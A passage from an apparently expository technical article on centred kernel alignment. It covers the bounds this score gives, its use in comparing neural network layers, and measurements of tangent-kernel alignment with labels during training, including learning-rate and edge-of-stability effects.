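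Cortes and colleagues also combined the same kernels into a weighted sum, choosing the non-negative weights that maximised its centred alignment. This is equivalent to finding the sum Σ vₖHKₖH that best fits yyᵀ by least squares, entry by entry. On all five data sets, the resulting kernel had lower error and higher alignment than kernels with equal weights or with weights learned together with the predictor. On Kinematics, the root-mean-square error fell from 0.138 with equal weights to 0.115. The gains in classification were smaller. On Splice, the error fell from 15.2 to 13.9 per cent, with standard deviations across the test folds of 2.2 and 1.3 points. The method overfitted less than the reweighting of 2001, probably because it fits only a handful of weights rather than one for every eigenvector.

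Higher alignment did not always mean lower error. Another experiment separated positive from negative product reviews using 4,000 kernels, each based on the count of one common two-word phrase. For reviews of kitchen products, equal weights gave an alignment of 0.039 and an error of 20.1 per cent. Weighting each kernel by its own alignment raised the combined alignment to 0.070 and lowered the error to 17.2 per cent. An SVM that learned a sparse set of weights also raised the alignment, to 0.058, but its error rose to 23.6 per cent. Reviews of electronics showed the same pattern.

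### What a high score guarantees

Cortes and colleagues replaced the faulty 2001 argument with a short proof. Here ρ is the centred score over the whole input distribution (in the first section, ρ was the ridge penalty) and K_c is the centred kernel. The proof assumes that the labels have mean zero and variance one, which for labels of ±1 means balanced classes. The target kernel is then already centred and has a root-mean-square value of 1, so ρ = E[yy′K_c(x, x′)]/√E[K_c²].

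Now consider the predictor

h*(x) = E[y′K_c(x, x′)] / √E[K_c²],

where the expectation in the numerator runs over x′ and its label y′. This is the Parzen window classifier again, with a centred kernel. It is also a linear readout, whose weight vector points from the centre of one class to the centre of the other when the labels are ±1. Multiplying h*(x) by y and averaging over all inputs gives exactly ρ.

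For classification, define

γ(x) = √(E[K_c(x, x′)²] / E[K_c²]),

where the upper expectation runs over x′ and the lower one over both inputs, and let Γ be the largest value of γ(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the root-mean-squares of its factors, y·h*(x) never exceeds Γ. The counting argument of 2001, with Γ as the most that one input can add to the average, then shows that the fraction classified correctly is at least ρ/Γ, so

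classification error ≤ 1 − ρ/Γ.

The 2001 proof used 1 in place of Γ. But the average of γ(x)² is 1, so Γ, the maximum of γ(x), is larger than 1 unless γ is constant. If the representation is a single neuron, γ(x) is the distance of its activation from the mean, measured in standard deviations. One outlier at three standard deviations therefore makes Γ at least 3, and the bound cannot then fall below 67 per cent.

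For regression, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the mean of h*(x)² is at most 1. Expanding the square gives

E[(y − h*(x))²] = E[h*(x)²] + E[y²] − 2E[y·h*(x)] ≤ 2(1 − ρ).

Always predicting zero has a squared error of 1, so this bound improves on it only when ρ exceeds 0.5.

This argument requires the labels to have mean zero, but Cortes and colleagues require only that E[y²] = 1. In the two-point example with α = 0.1, the centred score is 1, so the formula gives a squared error of zero. But h* predicts 0.2 and −1.8 where the labels are 1 and −1, so its squared error is 0.64. Standardising the labels first restores the bound.

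A better guarantee holds for the readout that fits the labels best. The centred score ρ is Σ λᵢcᵢ/√(Σ λᵢ²), where cᵢ is the share of the target along the i-th eigenvector of the centred Gram matrix, and λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The least-squares readout reproduces every component of the target with a nonzero eigenvalue, so its squared error on the sample is 1 minus the sum of those cᵢ. By Cauchy–Schwarz, ρ is at most √(Σ cᵢ²) over the same components, which is no larger than the sum of those cᵢ. The squared error of the best readout is therefore at most 1 − ρ. When the labels are ±1, each misclassified input adds at least 1 to the total squared error, so the classification error is also at most 1 − ρ, without the factor Γ. This bound applies only to the inputs used to compute the score. It does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs, because a readout with enough weights can fit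 any labels on a sample.

The scores that Cortes and colleagues obtained are too low for any of these bounds to be informative. The kernels in their main experiments scored between 0.08 and 0.28. The best kernel on Splice scored 0.124, for which even the bound 1 − ρ allows an error of 88 per cent, while the measured error was 13.9 per cent.

Their concentration theorem has a similar problem. It improves on the 2001 theorem by directly bounding the difference between the sample score and the score over the whole distribution, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs. But with 1,000 inputs and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is at least 7.1, although the score lies between 0 and 1. Even in the most favourable case, the bound doesn't drop below 1 until there are about 50,000 inputs.

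### Exact readouts with low scores

Cortes and colleagues say that they do not prove good alignment to be necessary for a good classifier. Nguyen and Ho had argued that high KTA is a sufficient condition for a good kernel but not a necessary one. Centring answers those of their objections that concern the position of the origin, but it does not answer their objection that any spread within a class lowers the score. Spread parallel to the boundary between the classes does not bring any input closer to that boundary, so the margin of an SVM stays the same. The tall rectangle of the previous section is an example. Its mean is already zero, so centring leaves its score at 0.24 although its readout is perfect.

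The effect is strong enough to reverse a comparison between two representations. Take 40 inputs, 20 in each class, with labels y. Let z be another vector of ±1 values that splits each class in half, so that y and z are orthogonal and both have mean zero. The first representation has two neurons, with activations y and √10·z. Its Gram matrix is yyᵀ + 10zzᵀ, with eigenvalues 40 and 400, and the target lies entirely along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 40. The centred score is

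40/√(40² + 400²) = 1/√101 ≈ 0.10.

A readout that uses only the first neuron is exact.

The second representation is a single neuron whose activation equals y, except that the sign is wrong for one input in each class, together 5 per cent of all inputs. The cosine between the activations and the labels is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. For a single centred feature, the score is the square of this cosine, 0.81. But no readout can make fewer than 5 per cent errors, because the two inputs with the wrong sign have the same activation as the correctly signed inputs in the other class. The noisy neuron therefore scores far higher than the exact representation, even though its best possible readout is less accurate.

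Nguyen and Ho proposed a different measure, FSM, which ranks this pair correctly. They project the inputs onto the line through the two class centres, add the two classes' standard deviations along that line, and divide by the distance between the centres. Smaller values are better, and some linear boundary has a training error of at most FSM²/(1 + FSM²). For the exact representation, the variation in z is perpendicular to the line, so FSM is 0. For the noisy neuron it is about 0.48, which gives a bound of 19 per cent. In their 2008 comparison on nine data sets, FSM gave the best kernel an average rank of 1.67, against 3.00 for KTA.

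FSM can also miss an exact readout, because it uses only one direction. Suppose the two activations are y + 3z and z. Subtracting three times the second from the first gives the label y. But the class centres differ only in the first activation, where each class has a standard deviation of 3, so FSM is 3 and the bound is 90 per cent.

### Learners with few labels or strong regularisation

A defender of alignment can reply that the exact readout of yyᵀ + 10zzᵀ is harder to find than a readout of the noisy neuron. The theory was about simple learners from the start. The guarantee of Cristianini and colleagues and its replacement both concern the Parzen window classifier, which fits no parameters.

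Suppose a learner receives one random labelled input from each class and chooses the readout with the smallest weights that fits both. In the exact representation, the two inputs have the same value of z half the time. When they do, they differ only in the first activation and the readout makes no errors. Otherwise they differ in both activations, and the learner misclassifies half of all inputs because it relies mostly on the second activation, which is larger. The expected error is therefore 25 per cent. With the noisy neuron, both labelled inputs usually have the right sign, and the error is then 5 per cent. Including the cases where one or both have the wrong sign, the expected error is 9.5 per cent. With only two labels, the representation with the higher score has the lower expected error.

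Regularisation has a similar effect. Dividing each Gram matrix by its Frobenius norm gives the same ridge penalty a comparable effect on both. With a penalty of 1, kernel ridge regression then has a squared error of 0.83 on the exact representation and 0.39 on the noisy neuron. With a penalty of 0.01, the errors are 0.008 and 0.19. The exact representation has the lower error when the penalty is below about 0.08. Gradient descent on the same two matrices at first reduces the error about eight times faster for the noisy neuron, but the exact representation has the lower error after about t = 8.3.

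The reply therefore holds for learners with few labels, a strong penalty or little training time. The spread along z that lowers the alignment score puts these learners at a disadvantage, and FSM does not reflect this. FSM is 0 for both yyᵀ and yyᵀ + 10zzᵀ, but with one label per class, the readout from yyᵀ is always perfect, while the readout from yyᵀ + 10zzᵀ has an expected error of 25 per cent.

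## Centred kernel alignment as a comparison of network layers, from 2019

The second Gram matrix in CKA can come from something other than labels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, replaced the label matrix with the Gram matrix of another hidden layer, so that the score compares two representations of the same inputs. This has since become a popular way to study networks. But a high score between two layers does not by itself imply that either fits a target.

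### CKA as a normalised measure of dependence

Kornblith and colleagues arrived at CKA through the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, proposed for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. For two kernels computed on the same m inputs, the usual estimate is

HSIC(K, K′) = tr(KHK′H) / (m − 1)²,

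where H is the centring matrix and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. (Unbiased estimators also exist.) The trace is the numerator of CKA, ⟨HKH, HK′H⟩_F. HSIC grows when one multiplies either layer's activations by a constant larger than 1. Normalising it removes this effect:

CKA(K, K′) = HSIC(K, K′) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(K′, K′)).

The factors of (m − 1)² cancel, which leaves the cosine that Cortes and colleagues had defined.

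For hidden-layer kernels there is a simpler formula. Let X be the table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract the mean from each column. Let Y be the same for the other layer. The Gram matrices are XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖_F², so

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

This is called linear CKA. Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other, so the numerator adds up the squared covariances of all such pairs. If each layer has only one neuron, the score is their squared correlation coefficient. The formula can also save a lot of computation, because a Gram matrix for 50,000 images has 2.5 billion entries, while XᵀX for a layer of 64 neurons has 4,096. Statisticians have called the same quantity the RV coefficient since 1976.

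Linear CKA is zero when no neuron in one layer is correlated with any neuron in the other, even if one layer determines the other. For example, a neuron that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often has zero covariance with its own square. A Gaussian kernel would detect this dependence, but Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and Gaussian kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

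### Rotations, scaling and other linear maps

A comparison of two layers should ignore some differences, such as the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. Reordering the neurons does not change CKA, and more generally neither does any rotation or reflection of the activation vectors, because these leave all inner products unchanged. CKA is also unaffected by shifts, because of the centring, and by multiplying all activations by the same positive number. But a comparison should not always ignore rotations. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the example of word representations in which each coordinate has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from dark to bright.

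CKA is not invariant to every invertible linear map, since such maps can stretch some directions more than others. There is a case for making a measure invariant to these maps too, because if a fully connected layer follows, one can multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹ without changing the function the network computes. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method for comparing layers, is invariant to all invertible linear maps. It finds a weighted sum of neurons in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares.

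Kornblith and colleagues proved that no index with this invariance can distinguish representations that are at least as wide as the sample. Suppose two layers have p neurons each, the sample has m inputs with m ≤ p, and each layer's m activation vectors are linearly independent. A linear map can send any m independent vectors to any other m independent vectors. It can also be made invertible by choosing suitably what it does to the remaining directions. So there is an invertible A with XA = Y, and for any third representation Z, an index s that ignores A must satisfy

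s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

X and Y would still have equal scores even if X came from a trained network and Y from an untrained one. Centring leaves at most m − 1 independent vectors, so for centred data the problem begins at a width of m − 1. More inputs would help, but some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are images in the training set.

Their other objection is that gradient descent is itself sensitive to stretching. The wide and tall rectangles of the earlier sections illustrate this. Halving the first coordinate and doubling the second turns the wide one into the tall one, so CCA gives them a similarity of 1. But with the kernel held fixed, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the left–right target from the tall rectangle. The Gram matrices have eigenvalues of 16 and 4 along the left–right and up–down patterns for the wide rectangle, and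 4 and 16 for the tall one, which gives

CKA = (16·4 + 4·16) / (16² + 4²) = 128/272 ≈ 0.47.

Rotation, by contrast, does not change the speed of learning. Kornblith and colleagues also observed that networks trained from different random initialisations have similar large principal components, the directions of greatest variance. An index that ignores stretching would discard this information.

Whether stretching should count depends on whether it matters that a readout needs large weights. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) make this connection exact in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. For a target z, they choose the readout Xw that maximises its inner product with z minus a penalty. If the penalty is on ‖w‖², the best weights are proportional to Xᵀz and the readout is proportional to XXᵀz, which is the Parzen window predictor again. They then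 do the same for Y and average the inner product of the two readouts over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance. After normalisation, this average equals linear CKA. If the penalty is instead on the size of the readout's output, the same calculation gives the mean squared correlation of CCA (for two layers of equal width). CKA, unlike CCA, therefore reflects a learner that penalises large weights.

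### Matching layers across random seeds

To test the indexes, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with the same ten-layer architecture but different random initialisations. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine would succeed 11.1 per cent of the time. They repeated the test with ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers, and recorded the activations at four positions within each sublayer.

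| Index | Convolutional networks (% correct) | Transformers (% correct, range over four positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| CKA with Gaussian kernels of three widths | 80.6–99.3 | 70.5–98.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC, not normalised | 22.2 | not reported |
| SVCCA (CCA after dropping small components) | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA (CCA with weighted correlations) | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
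| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA was almost perfect, while two of the CCA variants did no better than guessing. A third, which averages the correlations without squaring them, was right only 1.4 per cent of the time. On the Transformers, however, CCA did better than linear CKA at three of the four positions. The Transformer sublayers all have the same width, and the sample of 75,804 tokens was much larger than that width, so CCA had enough inputs. The test therefore supports CKA mainly for layers that are wide relative to the sample size.

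Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, repeated the test on small convolutional networks with 1,024 images and eight candidate layers. Linear CKA was right 94.4 per cent of the time and CCA 12.5 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among eight layers. Their own index, which compares how strongly layers respond to small changes in the input, reached 93.8 per cent without comparing activations.

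The test uses no labels. It assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar and checks whether an index gives them the highest similarity scores. An index can pass this test perfectly without measuring how well any layer represents a target.

### Labels, checkpoints and other networks

Researchers use CKA to compare a layer with the labels, with the same layer at another checkpoint (a saved state of the network from a different point in training), or with a layer of another network. Only the comparison with the labels measures fit to the target. Comparing checkpoints measures how much the layer's representation has changed.

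Suppose a layer initially places the four inputs from the earlier example at the corners of a square, with activations of ±1. Training could stretch the square into either the wide or the tall rectangle. CKA between the initial and final representations is 0.86 in both cases. But CKA with the left–right labels starts at 0.71 for the square, then rises to 0.97 for the wide rectangle or falls to 0.24 for the tall one.

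Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, studied such movement in unusual detail. They trained image classifiers for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), continuing long after the networks had fitted the training set almost perfectly. For each layer, they computed CKA between many pairs of epochs and plotted the results as a square map. Some maps showed blocks, or periods when the representation stayed similar, separated by faster changes. These changes happened at about the same time in all layers of a vision transformer, but not in ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Sharon and Dar relate the blocks to three phases of training, in which the network learns general features, then memorises atypical or mislabelled images, then continues training after the fit is perfect. The evidence for the boundary between the first two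 phases is partly circular, because they placed it by hand after looking at the CKA maps. They set the second boundary independently of the maps, at the epoch where the training error fell below 0.001.

Most surprisingly, when ResNet-18 was trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, its first layer late in training was more similar to its random initialisation than to its state at the earlier epochs with the lowest test error. This did not happen with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, or when they changed a setting of Adam so that it no longer effectively rescaled the gradients.

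CKA between checkpoints cannot establish that the layer had lost what it had learned. Sharon and Dar note that CKA does not explicitly use the task, and they added a measure that does. They fitted a linear classifier to the layer at each epoch and counted how often the classifiers from two epochs gave the same answer. By this measure, the first layer changed more than CKA had indicated, and its return towards the random state was sometimes only temporary. The measure captures agreement rather than accuracy, since two classifiers can give the same wrong answer.

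Studies of continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, show that activations can move a lot while performance improves. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, a 2026 study of a language model, the training method that moved the activations for mathematics questions the most also lowered the loss on mathematics the most. A different method had the lowest CKA, at 0.13, although its activations had moved less. The study ran each method only once.

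CKA can also stay high while activations change a great deal. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) reports CKA of 0.87 to 0.97 between neighbouring checkpoints in the later stages of a residual network, and about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. Correlations between the activation vectors fell substantially over the same intervals. Much of the change is thus consistent with rotations, which CKA ignores. A readout fitted before a rotation may fail afterwards, but refitting it would restore its original performance.

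A comparison with another network involves no target either. Recall the representation of 40 inputs with activations y and √10·z, where y is the label and z is unrelated to it. Compare it with a second network whose layer has a single neuron with activation z. CKA between the two is

400/√(400² + 40²) ≈ 0.995,

although the label can be read off exactly from the first layer and not at all from the second. As the result of Harvey and colleagues implies, CKA averages over all possible targets and gives the greatest weight to directions with large variance. The label is only one target, and here it lies along a direction with little variance.

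When two layers have a high CKA with each other and one has a high CKA with the labels, this limits how low the other layer's score with the labels can be. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and the angle between two vectors is never more than the sum of their angles to a third. If one layer has a CKA of 0.9 with the labels and 0.9 with another layer, the other layer must score at least 0.62 with the labels. If both values are 0.7, no minimum above zero is guaranteed.

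Researchers interested in performance therefore measure it separately. Kornblith and colleagues found that in a very deep convolutional network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. When they fitted a classifier to each layer, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers added little. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares networks with different training histories. It measures how much their representations differ as one minus the average CKA of two layers, and separately reports how often their predictions disagree.

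### One-hot labels and one class against the rest

When the second Gram matrix comes from labels, the score depends on the label coding. With several classes, the usual choice is one-hot coding, in which each label is a vector with a 1 in the position of its class and 0 elsewhere. Coding one class against all the others combined can give a very different score for the same layer.

The difference is clearest under neural collapse, a pattern that often appears in the last hidden layer of classifiers late in training. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) defines it as a state in which the activation vectors of each class gather at their mean, the class means are all the same distance from the overall mean, and every pair of class means is the same distance apart. With C classes, the cosine between any two centred class means is −1/(C − 1).

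If ten classes have equally many inputs and each class mean is a distance r from the overall mean, the centred Gram matrix has the entry r² for two inputs of the same class and −r²/9 for two of different classes. Centring the one-hot labels subtracts 0.1 from every coordinate. The inner product of two centred labels is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9 within a class and 2 × 0.9 × (−0.1) + 8 × 0.1² = −0.1 between classes. In both matrices the between-class entry is −1/9 of the within-class entry, so the matrices are proportional and CKA is 1.

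If the labels are coded as +1 for one class and −1 for the other nine, the centred labels lie in the span of the eigenvectors for the nine equal nonzero eigenvalues of the layer's centred Gram matrix. As in the earlier case of k equal eigenvalues, the readout is exact but the score is only 1/√9, or 0.33. The score is the same for any other division of the ten classes into two groups, and for a target that numbers the classes from 0 to 9. With 100 classes, the score would be 1/√99, or about 0.10.

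Suppose instead that a layer maps one class to one point and the other nine classes to another. Its CKA is 1 with the labels for one class against the rest, but 0.33 with the one-hot labels. No classifier using this layer can identify the class of more than 20 per cent of the inputs, because the nine classes share a point. A score of 0.33 can therefore come from a layer with an exact readout for the chosen labels or from one that cannot tell nine of the ten classes apart. If training then separated those nine classes until all ten were equidistant, the one-hot score would rise from 0.33 to 1, while the score for one class against the rest would fall from 1 to 0.33.

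## Alignment with the labels measured during training, from 2020

Computing CKA between a network's kernel and the labels repeatedly during training shows how the kernel's fit to the target changes. Baratin and colleagues published such measurements for tangent kernels in 2020, and other groups have since repeated them with different networks, layers and learning rates.

### The measuring procedure

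The measurement takes six steps.

1. Choose the checkpoints. They should include the untrained network and lie closest together in the first few epochs, when kernels change fastest. Some should come before the loss starts to fall, because a kernel can already align with the labels during that time (an effect called silent alignment).
2. Choose inputs that the network does not train on. Alignment on training labels can be inflated, as it was for the reweighted kernels of 2001. The same inputs should serve at every checkpoint, since a new sample would move the score by itself.
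3. Form the Gram matrix. For a hidden-layer kernel, record the layer's activations for the n inputs and take their inner products. For the tangent kernel, compute the gradient of every output for every input. With c outputs this gives nc gradients and a matrix with nc rows. To score a single layer, keep only the gradients with respect to that layer's weights.
4. Centre the matrix.
5. Code the labels. For an n × n matrix, one can use the Gram matrix of the one-hot labels. For an nc × nc matrix, Baratin and colleagues joined the one-hot labels of all inputs into a single vector Y with nc entries and used YYᵀ.
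6. Compute the cosine for each layer at each checkpoint, and compare it with the score at initialisation. This baseline is not zero: with 1,000 rows, even the identity matrix scores about 0.03.

*Spectral Reach* uses the gradient of the loss as the target in step 5. If the loss is the squared error, the score then measures how well the kernel fits the part of the labels that the network has yet to learn. This score can fall late in training while alignment with the labels themselves stays high.

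### Tangent kernels of VGG19 on CIFAR-10

In their main experiment, Baratin and colleagues trained VGG19, a convolutional network with 19 layers of weights, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They computed centred tangent kernels on batches of 100 images from both the training set and the test set. Each Gram matrix had 1,000 rows because the network has ten outputs per image, one for each class.

They looked at the eigenvalues first. By the time training accuracy reached 100 per cent, the largest eigenvalue and the average eigenvalue had both grown more than a hundredfold, and large eigenvalues had grown faster than small ones. To measure this concentration, they divided each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them, which gives shares μᵢ, and computed the effective rank as

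exp(−Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ).

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. Early in training, the effective rank dropped to less than 10 per cent of its initial value, and the share of the total made up by the 40 largest eigenvalues rose to more than 70 per cent. When half of the training labels were random, the effective rank still dropped to less than 20 per cent of its initial value.

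The eigenvalues alone do not determine alignment, but CKA with the labels also rose during training, on both training and test images. The trend was similar for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a fully connected network on MNIST, and it persisted without centring. Several intermediate layers of VGG19 scored above 0.5. Since no target can score more than λ_max/‖K‖_F, the square of the largest eigenvalue in those layers must be more than a quarter of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

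Baratin and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in a square lies inside a circle covering half the square, and plotted the eigenfunctions of the network's tangent kernel over the square. After some training, the circular boundary between the classes appeared in the leading eigenfunctions. Over 2,000 iterations, the twentieth eigenvalue fell from 1.5 per cent of the first eigenvalue to 0.2 per cent.

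The runs with random labels allow a more specific check, because the test labels stayed clean. With heavy label noise, while test accuracy was still rising, CKA was much higher for test images with their clean labels than for training images with their noisy ones. A gap is expected if the kernel follows the clean pattern. When half of the labels are random, the cosine between the clean and noisy label vectors is about 0.5, so a kernel that matched the clean labels perfectly would score only about 0.25 with the noisy ones. A kernel fitted to the noise would have scored higher on the training images. Later, when the network began to overfit and test accuracy fell, the effective rank on training images rose again. The layers' scores tended to peak at about the same time as test accuracy.

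### Easy and difficult examples

Baratin and colleagues tested whether a kernel aligns with some examples before others by mixing 10,000 MNIST digits with 1,000 difficult training examples. The difficult examples were digits with random labels in one version and images from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, in the other. They trained a fully connected network with six layers of 80 units and computed CKA separately on equal-sized subsets of the easy and difficult examples.

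Alignment rose faster and further on the easy examples in both versions. It also rose on the Japanese characters, but later. Baratin and colleagues interpret this as the network learning easy patterns first. The random labels support this interpretation, since they have no pattern to learn. The Japanese characters are weaker evidence because the digits outnumbered them ten to one. The digits therefore had far more influence on each gradient step, which could have delayed the characters' rise even if they were no harder to learn. Training on equal numbers of digits and characters would distinguish the two explanations.

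Deeper networks started to align later but then aligned faster. The ratio of alignment on easy examples to alignment on difficult ones also peaked higher in deeper networks, though it stayed high for fewer iterations. Training VGG19 with a learning rate of 0.003 instead of 0.01 made the early drop in effective rank end at a value about three times as high.

### Fast change in the first epochs

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how quickly the tangent kernel changes, but did not compare it with labels. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they took Gram matrices from checkpoints 0.4 epochs apart, subtracted their cosine from one and divided by the time between them. This "kernel velocity" was high at first, fell to a low value within two or three epochs, and then stayed roughly constant above zero. Lowering the learning rate during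 training, as is usual, could by itself slow the kernel's change, but the pattern was the same with a constant learning rate.

Fort and colleagues also made two copies of the network at various epochs and trained each copy further with its own random order of examples. When the copies were made at the very start, the error rose along the straight line between the copies' final weights, so they had ended in separate regions of low error. This barrier had disappeared for copies made a few epochs later, around the time of the slowdown.

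Fast change need not be useful change, so they tested the kernels directly. They trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation around the current weights, and continued training that. This amounts to learning with the tangent kernel fixed as it was at the chosen epoch. Kernels from the third or fourth epoch already gave an error at least three times lower than the initial kernel did. Kernels from epochs 30 to 90 roughly matched the accuracy of the full 200 epochs of normal training. (They stopped the linearised training where test error was lowest, which slightly flatters the fixed kernels.)

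This is more direct evidence of usefulness than an alignment curve, because it measures the error of a predictor that uses the kernel. The timing also matches what Baratin and colleagues found. But Fort and colleagues did not compute alignment with the labels, so their experiment does not show whether the score would have identified the better kernels.

### Alignment at different depths

Baratin and colleagues found that alignment was relatively low in the very top layers of VGG19. They had expected it to increase steadily towards the output, and had no intuitive explanation for why it didn't.

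For the last layer, the label coding provides one. Output j is w_j·h(x), where h(x) is the last hidden layer's activation vector. The gradient of this output with respect to the last layer's weights is h(x) in the row that holds w_j and zero in all other rows. Gradients of different outputs are therefore perpendicular, and the layer's tangent Gram matrix consists of c identical blocks along the diagonal, each equal to the hidden-layer Gram matrix. The single vector Y cannot match c separate blocks. With equally large classes, and centring within each block, the last layer's score is

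(CKA of the last hidden layer with the one-hot labels) / √(c(c − 1)).

For ten classes it cannot exceed 1/√90 ≈ 0.11, even under neural collapse, when the CKA in the numerator is 1. Centring the whole matrix at once cannot raise this limit. A layer-by-layer plot with this coding will therefore always show a low value at the last layer, whatever the network has learned. The formula does not cover the layers just below the last one.

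Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same rise and fall across the layers of fully connected networks and explained the peak by how signals pass through an untrained network. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula, each layer's term is a forward similarity between activations multiplied by a backward similarity between gradients. Both lose information about the inputs as they pass through layers. In a very wide random network, the forward similarity approaches the same value for every pair of inputs, and the remaining differences shrink as 1/l² at layer l. The backward similarity passes through all the layers above, and in a network with L layers it shrinks as (l/L)³ when l is much smaller than L.

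Their hypothesis is that alignment peaks where the two losses are comparable. Setting 1/l² equal to l³/L³ gives l⁵ = L³, so

l is proportional to L^(3/5).

If the constant of proportionality were 1, the peak would be at layer 4 of 10 and at layer 16 of 100.

Lou and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 100 layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and report an excellent match with the predicted exponent. However, they chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy at each depth, and on CIFAR-10 this fell from 0.005 at 10 layers to 0.0001 at 100. In a separate comparison on Fashion-MNIST, dividing the learning rates by four moved the peak towards the output. The deeper networks may therefore have peaked at later layers partly because they trained more slowly. The theory also assumes a single output, for which the limit of 0.11 does not arise, while the networks in the experiments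 had ten outputs. In other architectures the peak was elsewhere, in the middle of VGG19 and very near the end of ResNet-18.

They justify the score by considering the first gradient step when only layer l can change. This step moves the outputs towards the labels by an amount proportional to the numerator of the layer's CKA. But the score divides by the kernel's size, so a layer with a small kernel can have the highest alignment in the network and still contribute little to learning.

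Lou and colleagues also split each layer's score into two factors:

CKA = (1/√R) × Σ (λᵢ/λ₁)cᵢ, with R = Σ λᵢ²/λ₁².

The stable rank, R, is another measure of effective rank. The sum measures how far the labels lie along the leading eigenvectors. For VGG19 trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels, the stable rank was low at both learning rates, 0.02 and 0.001. The sum came close to 1 in intermediate layers with the larger learning rate but was small in every layer with the smaller one. The larger learning rate therefore raised alignment mainly by turning the leading eigenvectors towards the labels.

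### Large learning rates and the edge of stability

*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) connects this turning with a known instability of gradient descent. The sharpness of a loss is its largest curvature in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature in some direction is λ and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. When a network trains by gradient descent on the full training set, its sharpness typically rises to 2/η and then fluctuates around that value, a regime called the edge of stability. With squared error, the sharpness is almost proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the tangent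 kernel.

Jiang and colleagues trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, with labels of ±1. They started all runs from the same weights and stopped them at about the same training loss rather than after the same number of steps, because a network gets further in each step when the learning rate is larger. Runs with larger learning rates ended with higher KTA between the tangent kernel and the labels, and larger shares cᵢ of the target lay along the leading eigenvectors. They saw the same shift in a two-layer linear network, where the relative sizes of the eigenvalues hardly changed, so the gain there did not come from a more concentrated spectrum.

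Within a run, alignment rose fastest while the sharpness was falling. For the four-layer network with a learning rate of 0.1, the changes were:

| Steps | Sharpness | Change in KTA | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72–75 | falling | +0.0086 | +0.0029 |
| 75–96 | rising | +0.0065 | +0.0003 |
| 96–102 | falling | +0.0287 | +0.0048 |
| 102–117 | rising | −0.0210 | −0.0014 |
| 117–120 | falling | +0.0195 | +0.0065 |

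KTA rose by 0.057 over the 12 steps with falling sharpness and dropped by 0.015 over the 36 steps with rising sharpness. In VGG-11, one three-step fall in sharpness raised KTA by 0.10. In a small vision transformer, KTA rose by 0.021 over three falls in sharpness but lost almost half of this gain between them. Measuring KTA only every 50 steps would show a steady rise and miss these cycles.

Jiang and colleagues tested more directly whether falling sharpness causes the increase, since timing alone does not establish this. They used the central flow, a smooth curve that follows the average path of gradient descent at the edge of stability. It equals gradient descent with infinitesimal steps plus a penalty on sharpness. When they removed the penalty partway through training and continued from the same weights, KTA stayed lower than under the central flow. Since the two paths differed only in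 the penalty, this supports a causal role for reduced sharpness.

The effect of the learning rate also appeared in a ResNet-20 and in BERT-small, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. It remained when each step used a random batch of 256 or 1,024 images. However, sharpness does not go through clear cycles with random batches, so the increases in alignment could not be linked to falls in sharpness.

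Their analysis of the two-layer linear network explains the mechanism. After a short initial phase, the tangent Gram matrix has approximately the form

K = c²G + vvᵀ,

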